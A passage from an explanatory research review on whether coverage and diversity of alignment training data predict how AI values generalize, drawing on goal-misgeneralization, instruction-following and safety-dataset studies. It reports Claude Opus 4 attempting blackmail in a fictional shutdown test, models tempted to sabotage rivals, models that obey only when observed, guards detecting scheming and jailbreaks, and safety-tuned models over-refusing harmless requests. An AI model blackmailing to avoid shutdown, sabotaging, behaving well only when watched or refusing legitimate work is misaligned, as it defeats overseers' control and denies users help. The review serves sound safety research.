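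Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this precisely for levels, which are individual configurations of an environment. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy optimal for the proxy goal scores more than $C$ below the maximum on the intended goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a maze distinguishing, but not if the cheese lies on the only path to the corner.

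A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The danger is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theory allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$: training may produce any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With scores between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy meets this standard in training and still pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where it falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

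$$\text{training loss} \le \alpha \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{deployment loss} > \beta C.$$

A model can score well on training data that covers every cell of a map without learning the intended value. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples of report writing in each cell of the 18-cell map of temptations, roles and tools. In each cell, 990 reports contain good news and 10 contain bad news, so distinguishing situations make up 1% of the data. A model that always pleases the reader scores 1 on 17,820 examples and 0 on the other 180, for an average of 0.99. With a tolerance of 2%, the model passes because its average is at least 0.98. If half the reports in deployment contain bad news, its average falls to 0.5.

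Every score based on filled cells is 100% for this dataset, and the examples are evenly spread. Adding "good or bad news" to the map gives it 36 cells, all of which contain examples, so cell coverage is still 100%. Normalized entropy falls from 1.00 to 0.82, which might prompt the developer to look more closely. But the developer would only add this dimension after thinking of the proxy goal. Every proxy goal has its own set of distinguishing situations, so a dataset could contain many for one proxy and none for another.

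Theorem 1 shows that a proxy-following policy could pass, not that training would find one. It also does not guarantee safety once the share of distinguishing situations exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the share is 5% and the tolerance is still 2%. A model that fails in every distinguishing situation scores 0.95 and does not pass. But a model that fails in only two-fifths of them scores 0.98 and passes, and its failures could be in the situations that matter most in deployment. Smaller mistakes are also easier to miss. A model that loses only 0.2 points each time it follows the proxy could do so in every distinguishing situation and pass, even when these make up 10% of the data.

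### How many distinguishing situations are enough?

Early experiments used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain how AI systems can draw the wrong lesson from correct feedback.

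The training levels were diverse, since a program generated each one with a different arrangement of obstacles, but the coin's position never varied. Randomizing its position in only 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

Varying the right feature a little may not be enough, however. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer who recorded only whether the cheese's position varied would have counted position as covered even when the region was too small for the agent to learn the right goal.

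In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in a game with monsters. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point when a monster hit it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no points but destroyed attacking monsters. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful, then tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying all the monsters, it continued to collect shields at the expense of apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes that included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

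The 25-step agent had enough information to learn the intended goal, because it sometimes ate apples and never earned a point for a shield. But preferring shields lowered its training score very little. A coverage score might show that the data contains the relevant evidence, but that evidence must also affect the training score enough to change what the model learns.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. Training levels had many chests and few keys, which made hoarding keys a good proxy goal.

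With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, about 10% of levels had to be distinguishing ones for the mouse to learn the intended goal in the corner and keys games. In the dish game, 1% was enough, though the three games were otherwise alike. In the coin game, 2% had already made a large difference. A developer therefore could not use any one of these figures as a target for every value.

### Training on the worst cases

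Instead of setting the share of distinguishing situations in advance, a developer can search for situations in which the model does badly. Minimax regret training does this with an adversary that chooses the training levels. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible score and the policy's own score:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

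The adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the model trains on them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes without anyone needing to know beforehand that the corner is a proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective, unlike average score, rules out goal misgeneralization within the space of levels the adversary can choose from. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be optimal on all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of those levels in deployment. The model that always pleases its readers would fail this standard because its regret when the news is bad is 1, well above the tolerance of 0.02.

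The adversary has to select mazes for high regret, not just low scores. If it selected for low scores alone, it could choose unsolvable mazes, which would teach the mouse nothing about cheese.

Practical versions of this method are less reliable than the theorem implies. One version saves high-regret levels from a random stream and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also edits those levels to make similar ones. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the intended goal with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. With exact regret values, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

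Those exact values came from an algorithm that solved each maze. Without it, the researchers estimated the best possible score from the best result the agent had achieved on that level. In the keys game, this made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by luck. The estimated best score was then too low, which made serious failures look minor. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

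The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. If the random stream contained none, replaying old levels could not create them. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Applying this to values would be harder. No algorithm computes the best response to an ethical dilemma, and the score for each response has to be right in the unusual cases where a developer is most likely to have specified it badly. Regret also depends on what the current model does, so you can't calculate it from a dataset alone. Coverage metrics have a disadvantage here because they can identify an empty cell but not whether the model would fail there.

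### Which goal does a model learn?

If the training data fits two goals equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof does not show how often this happens.

It can be hard to guess which feature an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently following color more than shape. But in Brown and Young's (2026) *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained to reach colored shapes in mazes usually followed shape more than color.

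Brown and Young trained 108 agents, some on one goal and others on two goals in sequence, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Most of these choices had never come up in training, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the final preferences. Coverage scores would be the same for either order. Brown and Young had more success with a model of how preferences develop throughout training, which predicted behavior in new environments well.

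Language models can also learn proxy goals from a few examples. Shah and colleagues showed a model ten dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions with two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$, by asking for their values. The model then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the researchers asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

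### Would more varied data solve the problem?

Adding the missing situations to the training data is a simple fix for most of these failures. Alignment researchers disagree about whether it would also work for the values of advanced language models.

Proponents of broader data point out that developers have trained models largely on chats and modest tasks, then relied on the lessons carrying over to far more serious decisions, such as whether to evade human control. These proponents argue that it would be safer to train on those decisions directly, in many different contexts, so that the model learns which details are irrelevant. One compares this to teaching a network to recognize forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four, but it may fail on two or six. On this view, developers should extend the training data beyond the decisions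 they expect the model to face, even if they can include only a few examples of each.

Shah and colleagues also recommend more diverse data, but they doubt that anyone can anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity. They imagine an AI assistant that learns to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always meets her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. Once the pandemic begins, it keeps booking restaurants and tries to talk her out of a video call. None of the training examples included a pandemic, and few developers would have thought to put that feature on a coverage map.

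Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, state the case for variety mathematically. They replace a single training objective with many specific requirements, each of which sets an acceptable level of failure, on a given measure, for one type of situation. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover ordinary driving and another rare hazards. Once the car drives well enough on ordinary roads, further improvement there cannot compensate for hitting a pedestrian. A developer trains on some of the requirements and hopes that the model will also satisfy the rest.

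Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can calculate how many requirements are needed to test a finished model. Suppose a developer draws 120 new requirements at random and tests each on 35 new examples, with failure measured from 0 to 1. If the model violated more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. But they don't establish how many requirements a developer must train on before a model will satisfy unseen ones, which is the number a coverage target would need. They note that even for ordinary machine learning, theoretical limits are often too loose to explain how well neural networks generalize.

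Some theorems about pretraining and preference learning use "coverage" in its other sense, the probability that a model or dataset assigns to good responses, so they don't fill this gap. *The Coverage Principle* measures how often a response drawn from the training distribution is at least $N$ times less likely under the model. This matters because later training can only reward responses that the model sometimes produces. If a good answer has a probability of 0.001, ten attempts have only about a 1% chance of including it. A model could have excellent coverage in this sense even if its alignment data left most cells on a map empty.

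One objection to broader data is that the feedback may be wrong. If human raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, the highest-scoring model will be a flatterer, and more examples with the same bias will reinforce the flattery. Proponents can fairly answer that this calls for better feedback, not narrower data, but their answer concedes that coverage helps only where the feedback is reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume reliable feedback in their theorems.

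Another objection is that a model can discover mistakes in its skills from their results, but not mistakes in its values. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with 2. If it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the bridge will fail in simulation, and a capable model can trace the error. A model that has learned to want people to depend on it gets no such signal, and if it reflects on this desire, it will judge it by the values it already has. Developers could train the model to want whatever values they intended, but it would have to learn that desire from the same imperfect training. This is a good reason not to assume that values will generalize as well as skills. Broader data may still help, though, and the original training data is arguably more important because later experience won't correct its gaps.

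More training can make behavior worse outside the range of the data. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that refused three of six task types after training on the other three. They designed the models to fail this way, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

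Broader data helps least when the missing examples cannot exist. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) compare a model that always follows a rule with one that follows it only when someone might notice a violation in *Norms at a Price*. They accept that more diverse data can fix the classic cases of goal misgeneralization. But to train on a situation, a developer has to score the model's behavior in it, which by definition makes the situation observed. In the terms of Theorem 1, the share of distinguishing situations is exactly zero, so the model that obeys only when observed can pass even if training is otherwise perfect. Minimax regret does not help either, because the adversary cannot score unobserved behavior.

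A developer could respond by disguising some training situations to seem unobserved. If the disguise works, the model will misbehave there and training can correct it. Baum and colleagues reply that this only adds situations where the model has a reason to behave. The model could then learn to rely on whatever cues still separate scored situations from unscored ones. This reply assumes that such cues exist and that the model can detect them, so how much it matters in practice depends on how well models recognize when their behavior is scored.

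Baum and colleagues do not claim that training will produce the model that obeys only when observed. A preference for simple rules would favor the model that always obeys, because it never has to work out whether anyone is watching. But a tendency to reuse existing abilities could favor the model that obeys only when observed, because language models already pick up on subtle features of their context. Both models would fit the training data equally well, so a developer could not use any measure of that data to determine which one training had produced.

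## Do coverage and diversity scores track generalization across datasets?

The most direct way to find out is to build many datasets that have different scores but match in size and quality, train a copy of the same model on each, and test every copy in situations that none of the datasets contain.

Each dataset counts as only one observation in such a study, however many examples it contains, because it yields one score and one trained model. Suppose researchers use 30 datasets and find a correlation of 0.45 between coverage and good behavior. To get a 95% confidence interval, they can convert the correlation $r$ to

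$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of datasets, and convert both results back. Here $z$ is 0.485 and the margin is 0.377, so the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.70. At the low end, coverage would account for about 1% of the variation in behavior, and at the high end for about half. Even with 100 datasets, the interval would run from 0.28 to 0.59.

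Trying many scores also makes a chance correlation more likely. With 30 datasets, a correlation stronger than 0.36 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. If researchers tried 12 independent scores, none of them related to behavior, the chance that at least one would look significant would still be 46%.

### The size problem in software testing

Software engineers have studied a very similar question, which is whether tests with higher code coverage find more faults. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that run during testing. Adding tests usually raises coverage and also catches more faults, so the two can rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. The size of a training dataset can confound comparisons in the same way.

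A partial correlation checks for this. It estimates how closely coverage $C$ and effectiveness $B$ are related once size $N$ is held constant:

$$r_{CB\cdot N} = \frac{r_{CB} - r_{CN}\,r_{BN}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CN}^2)(1-r_{BN}^2)}}.$$

Suppose coverage and effectiveness correlate at 0.6, while size correlates with coverage at 0.8 and with effectiveness at 0.7. The partial correlation between coverage and effectiveness, controlling for size, is then only 0.09.

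In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes published one of the first large studies of whether a software test suite's coverage correlates with its effectiveness. They measured effectiveness with mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) reports that they found a low to moderate correlation when they controlled for the number of tests.

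Other studies reached different conclusions. According to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), Wong, Horgan, London and Mathur found that fault detection correlated more closely with coverage than with test suite size, and Namin and Andrews found that both mattered. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes research that found no significant correlation between a project's code coverage and the number of bugs found after release. Of these measures, post-release bugs are the closest to value generalization, because users run software in ways its testers did not choose. But projects also differ in many ways besides coverage.

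In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this kind of research with tests written by language models. They had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 methods (small units of code) from 17 Java projects. Each method had a faulty and a corrected version. When the models worked from the corrected version, some coverage measures helped identify which models wrote better tests, even after the researchers controlled for size. When the models worked from the faulty version, coverage was no longer a reliable indicator.

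A likely reason is that a test can run a faulty line without checking that the result is right. A model given buggy code may treat the buggy behavior as intended and write a test that expects it. Similarly, a training example in which a user asks for honest feedback and gets flattery still counts toward coverage of honest feedback.

Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that size explained their correlations, unlike the earlier work they were replicating. The effect of size is therefore worth checking in each new setting, and the result for code may not hold for alignment data.

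### NovelSum and chat quality

The study that introduced NovelSum, the diversity score that combines distance and density, comes closest to the ideal design. Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, using several selection methods and giving some datasets many duplicates. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 grade its answers on two chat benchmarks. They then compared NovelSum with 11 older measures, and repeated the experiment with 25 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows how closely some of the scores correlated with chat quality.

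| Score | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Entropy across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

Facility location looked useful for LLaMA but nearly useless for Qwen. The researchers computed embeddings with the model they were training, so the scores changed along with the model. A developer who validates a score on one model should therefore check it again on the next.

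NovelSum held up much better, but its correlation is sensitive to its settings. With LLaMA, removing the extra weight on nearby examples lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.55, and doubling the exponent on the density factor lowered it to 0.76. If the researchers chose the settings partly because they worked well on LLaMA, the Qwen result is the fairer estimate.

The 53 datasets are also not fully independent, because many are repeat runs of the same selection method. But even if they amounted to only ten independent observations, a correlation of 0.97 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.99, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

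Differences in data quality are a more serious concern. The comparison included random samples from two other collections, Alpaca and Dolly, which had low NovelSum scores and produced weak models, but the models may have been weak because the answers in those collections were worse. The datasets with only 100 unique examples, each repeated 100 times, had the lowest scores and produced the weakest models, but few developers would need a metric to rule them out. Four selection methods and random sampling all drew on the main pool, and their average NovelSum scores ranged only from 0.671 to 0.693. The correlation between those five averages and chat quality is about 0.79, but five points are too few to establish much.

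The researchers also tested whether choosing training data to raise its NovelSum score improves the model, which is a stronger test than a correlation. They repeatedly added whichever example would contribute the most novelty until they had 10,000. The resulting model scored 1.55 on their combined measure of chat quality, compared with 1.32 for the best competing method and 1.20 for random selection.

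This is good evidence that a score computed from data can predict chat quality, but it isn't evidence about values, because neither benchmark includes situations where the model has a reason to misbehave.

### Which kind of diversity?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, controlled quality more carefully by collecting 117,000 instructions, discarding the original responses and having a single model write new ones. They then built several series of equal-sized datasets, each ranging from the least to the most diverse they could make. Each series varied the number of topics, of finer tags describing what a text involves, or of different tokens, in either the instructions or the responses.

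A model scored 50 if it did as well as one trained on 10,000 random examples. With 10,000 training examples, going from the fewest to the most topics in the instructions raised the score by about 2 points, and doing the same with tags raised it by about 5. More token variety in the responses also raised the score by about 5 points, but in the instructions it lowered the score by about 5. With 30,000 examples, token variety in the responses raised the score by about 10 points, while topic variety in the instructions raised it by only about 1.5.

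More diverse data can make a model better or worse, depending on what varies. This matters for coverage maps of alignment data because they mostly describe situations and contain little information about the responses.

Response length predicted performance better than any of the diversity measures, with a correlation of 0.73. Li and colleagues therefore built another series in which every response was about 500 tokens long. Token variety in the responses still improved performance, so length was not the whole explanation. But the clear positive relationship disappeared when they counted whole words instead of the model's own tokens, a substitution a developer could easily make without expecting it to matter.

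### Following unfamiliar instructions

Tests of general chat quality don't separate familiar situations from new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) separates them for the simple skill of obeying constraints on the form of an answer, such as a maximum number of sentences. A short program can check whether a response obeys, so the results don't depend on a grader's opinion.

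IFEval, a popular benchmark, tests 25 constraint templates, and some developers had built training data from the same list. Many leading models scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 58 new templates for a test called IFBench, and strong models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. High scores on the familiar constraints were therefore a misleading measure of how well models follow constraints in general.

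The researchers also wrote 29 training templates that appeared in neither test. They trained models by reinforcement learning on these 29 plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the familiar templates. Models trained with all 25 did best on the familiar test, while performance on the unseen test changed much less.

Going from 5 familiar templates to 25 would have raised a coverage score over all 112 templates in the three lists from 30% (34 templates) to 48% (54 templates). But all 20 added templates belong to the familiar test, so the higher score mostly predicts better performance on what the model has already practiced.

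Variety did help in other ways. Pyatkin and colleagues report that a larger and more varied set of training constraints improved generalization overall. They also found that training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with at most three, even though prompts in the familiar test had at most three constraints and those in the unseen test had at most two. This fits the idea behind t-way coverage that combinations matter. However, a prompt with six constraints also gives the model more to learn from than a prompt with one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of combining them.

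Many templates contain a number, and the range of that number mattered too. In one comparison, a model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap the test range consistently did worse than models trained on the test range itself. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better. A coverage map with one cell per template would give all three kinds of training set the same score.

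Some gaps also hurt performance more than others. Removing all constraints about length, or all those about keywords, lowered performance on the familiar test the most, while removing those about letter case, or about easily detected formats, barely changed it.

With the full method, one model improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on the familiar test and from 25.5% to 44.6% on the unseen one. The gain on unseen constraints was large, but the model still failed more than half of the time. It also got worse at ordinary chat, and its score on the AlpacaEval benchmark dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, if asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, such a model might avoid repetition but write a worse recipe.

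That tradeoff may be avoidable. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs checked simple constraints such as length, and a language model judged others such as style. One trained model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while another's fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The models also improved at multilingual and multi-turn instructions after training only on single-turn English ones. But the paper did not compare datasets with different amounts of variety, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from variety.

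These are the clearest tests of a coverage-like property on unseen cases, but obeying a word limit is much easier to specify than honesty. The user also states the word limit in the prompt, whereas a model in the blackmail scenario has to identify an ethical problem that the prompt doesn't state.

### Small safety datasets

If coverage matters more than size, a small, well-chosen safety dataset should be able to beat a large one. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *STAR-1*. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000. A model then wrote a response to each, reasoning from a written safety policy. They kept the 2,368 examples that another model rated perfect on three criteria, then removed examples from the most common topics and sources until 1,000 remained.

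They used these 1,000 examples to fine-tune reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. A model with 7 billion parameters gave safe responses 93.3% of the time, averaged across four benchmarks, compared with 45.4% before training. The same model reached only 70.6% when trained instead on 40,000 examples from an older dataset, SafeChain. Training on a random 1,000 of those examples worked almost as well, at 67.1%.

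Experiments on STAR-1 suggest that its safety results come from its responses more than its balance of topics. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 of their own lower-rated examples, the safety rate was 83.9%. When they kept the original examples but removed the written reasoning, it was 79.2%. They did not try a set with equally good responses and fewer topics, which they would need to measure the effect of coverage.

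The STAR-1 models also refused too many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Adding 915 harmless variants of the harmful requests raised two models' answer rate on harmless borderline requests from 68.9% to 78.1% and lowered their safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. STAR-1 already covered all eight categories on its map, but these were all categories of harm, so the map had no cell for harmless requests that look dangerous.

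Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, fine-tuned a model on math problems mixed with a smaller number of harmful examples, which tend to erase a model's existing safeguards. To counteract this, they added safety examples and varied how similar these were to the fine-tuning data. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 68.8% of the time with the least similar examples, 11.4% with fairly similar ones, and 16.6% with the most similar ones.

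Chen and colleagues think the most similar examples were redundant and left other kinds of harm uncovered. That is plausible, but the comparison varied similarity, not coverage. The large improvement came from relevance, and a diversity score that ignores relevance would have missed it. The experiment measured the model's behavior, so it is more useful here than a test of chat quality. But the defense protects existing safeguards during later training, which is a different problem from teaching a value that extends to new situations.

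### Detecting unfamiliar failures

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of variety in guard models' training data. They first trained guards on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven types of failure, such as scheming and extreme flattery. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 31% across the seven excluded types.

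The researchers then added examples of six of the types and tested the guard on the seventh. An improvement could mean that the guard had learned something general from the variety, or just that one of the six types resembled the seventh. To tell these apart, they also trained six guards, each with only one of the added types, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Together, the six guards had access to the same examples as the single guard, so if the single guard did better, it must have gained something from seeing all the types together.

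| Type held out of training | No added types | Any of six guards, one added type each | One guard, all six added types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
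| Jailbreaks (tricks to bypass safeguards) | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

Training a single guard on all six types clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, made little difference for most of the others, and hurt jailbreak detection. With all six base models that Feng and colleagues tried, the single guard was better at detecting scheming but worse at detecting attempts to control the user. It was also worse at detecting jailbreaks with five of the six.

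The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six separate guards may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, and flagging more conversations makes it easier to catch failures. The small declines are therefore weak evidence that variety does harm, and the gain on scheming is probably an underestimate.

The single guard also beat the guard with no added types in every row, but the size of the gain varied widely. Coverage rose from zero to six of the seven types in every row, yet detection rose by 44 points for scheming and by only 2 for insecure code. A coverage score alone could not have predicted this difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on data diversity alone to handle unfamiliar failures.

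In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a score across many datasets. They generated examples of four kinds of bad response (toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated, and unfaithful to a source document) by altering a model's internal activations as it wrote. They then trained a detector on each of 112 datasets, 28 for each kind.

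The usual score for such examples combines how strongly they show the intended fault with how coherent they are. For sycophancy, this score had a correlation of 0.38 with the detector's accuracy, and adding a measure of diversity raised the correlation to as much as 0.43. For unfaithfulness, adding diversity raised the correlation from −0.05 to as much as 0.27. With diversity included, the correlations were positive for all four kinds of response but statistically significant only for sycophancy and toxicity.

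These gains are modest and come from small samples. With 28 datasets, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.69, so it is not clearly different from 0.38. The score also combines diversity with two measures of quality, so it is hard to tell how much diversity contributed. In a follow-up on unfaithfulness, where the researchers altered only one layer of the model at a time, the combined score correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.62 to 0.65 across 24 datasets.

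Even strong and consistent results for detectors would not show whether coverage predicts how values generalize. A detector judges finished conversations, where misconduct can't help it achieve a goal. A model might recognize blackmail in someone else's transcript but still use it to pursue a goal it has been given. More varied examples could therefore improve its recognition of blackmail without changing its behavior.

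### The missing test for values

No published study appears to have scored many alignment datasets for coverage, trained a model on each, and correlated the scores with how the models act on their values in new situations. The closest studies use other predictors. Liu and colleagues use a model's internal activations to predict the effects of training on a value, and *Alignment Forecasting* uses a model's ratings of the training examples.

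Such a study would be expensive but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 datasets, or about 37 if the true correlation were 0.45. Yang and colleagues already built 53 datasets to study chat quality, and Li and colleagues trained hundreds of models.

Making the datasets comparable would be harder. Having one model write all the responses, as Li and colleagues did, would reduce differences in quality. But if the datasets are the same size, the one with broader coverage has fewer examples per cell. For example, a dataset of 10,000 examples can have 1,000 in each of 10 cells or 10 in each of 1,000 cells. If the broader dataset did worse, 10 examples per cell might have been too few to teach anything. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison at several sizes.

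Studies of this question would also need precise measurements of behavior. If half the variation in the models' test results were random noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.42, and the number of datasets needed for an 80% chance of detecting it would rise from 20 to 42. Testing each model on more scenarios would reduce the noise, and would usually cost less than training more models.

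## What happened when developers changed what their alignment data covered?

Developers have changed parts of their own alignment data and measured how their models' behavior changed. None of these experiments computed a coverage score, but several changed only one thing, so we can estimate how a score would have changed and compare that with the change in behavior.

### The missing tool use

Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in as many as 96% of runs of the fictional shutdown test, according to Kutasov and colleagues. They considered three explanations: rewards in the safety training had accidentally encouraged the behavior, it was a side effect of training for skills such as coding, or gaps in the safety training had left the model to fall back on habits from pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. The safety data included almost no tool use, which had not mattered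 while people used Claude mainly for chat. They think that when the model was given an inbox and threatened with shutdown, it continued the prompt as a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to act.

Most of the developers' evidence for this is indirect. They ran a scaled-down version of the alignment training on a smaller model. Its rate of misbehavior fell only slightly before leveling off, so more of the same data would probably not have solved the problem. Better safety examples and stories about well-behaved AIs did lower the rate. Further reinforcement learning did not undo these gains, though it might have if the rewards had been encouraging blackmail.

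Kutasov and colleagues tested the gap most directly by changing the reinforcement learning environments. They left the user's messages as they were, but added tool definitions and wrote more varied and complex system prompts (the background instructions a model receives before a conversation). Some of the new prompts described circumstances in which helping with a harmful request might be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and every conversation still had a human user. Even so, a model trained on a mix that included these environments improved faster on the honeypot tests, by a small but significant margin.

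This is reasonable evidence that the gap mattered, although the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have produced the gain. The size of the gain is a problem for coverage scores. Adding unused tools to half of the examples would raise coverage of the 18-cell map of temptations, roles and tools from 50% to 100%, but behavior improved much less. The map also can't distinguish tools the model uses from tools that only appear in the prompt.

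### Same situations, different responses

Adding the missing agentic scenarios only partly fixed the problem, which suggests that their absence was not the only cause. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a second model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation. This is the dataset that lowered average misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They also tried choosing transcripts with the preference model that scored Claude's responses in ordinary training, but this worked even less well. They suspect that the preference model was no better than Claude at judging good behavior in such situations.

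They then improved the responses by adding temporary instructions to the system prompt during generation. These told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and were removed before training. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but gave different reasons. In one of the original transcripts, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats decides against sabotaging a rival after a discussion mostly about its own goals. In one of the improved transcripts, an AI reasons that altering performance data would be falsifying records, and decides to object openly and go through proper channels.

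| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, original responses (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
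| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

The model misbehaved five times as often after training on the original responses as it did after training on a similar amount of data with ethical reasoning. Response quality mattered more here than filling the gap in coverage.

It is less certain that the stated reasons made the responses better. The temporary instructions encouraged transparency and deference to humans as well as ethical reasoning. (This reasoning is the explanation a user would see, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.) The responses may also have been longer, and the check with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set would not have removed a difference in length. The experiments on STAR-1, the small safety dataset, are a cleaner comparison because only the written reasoning was deleted, and this made the trained model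 less safe.

### Advice to users

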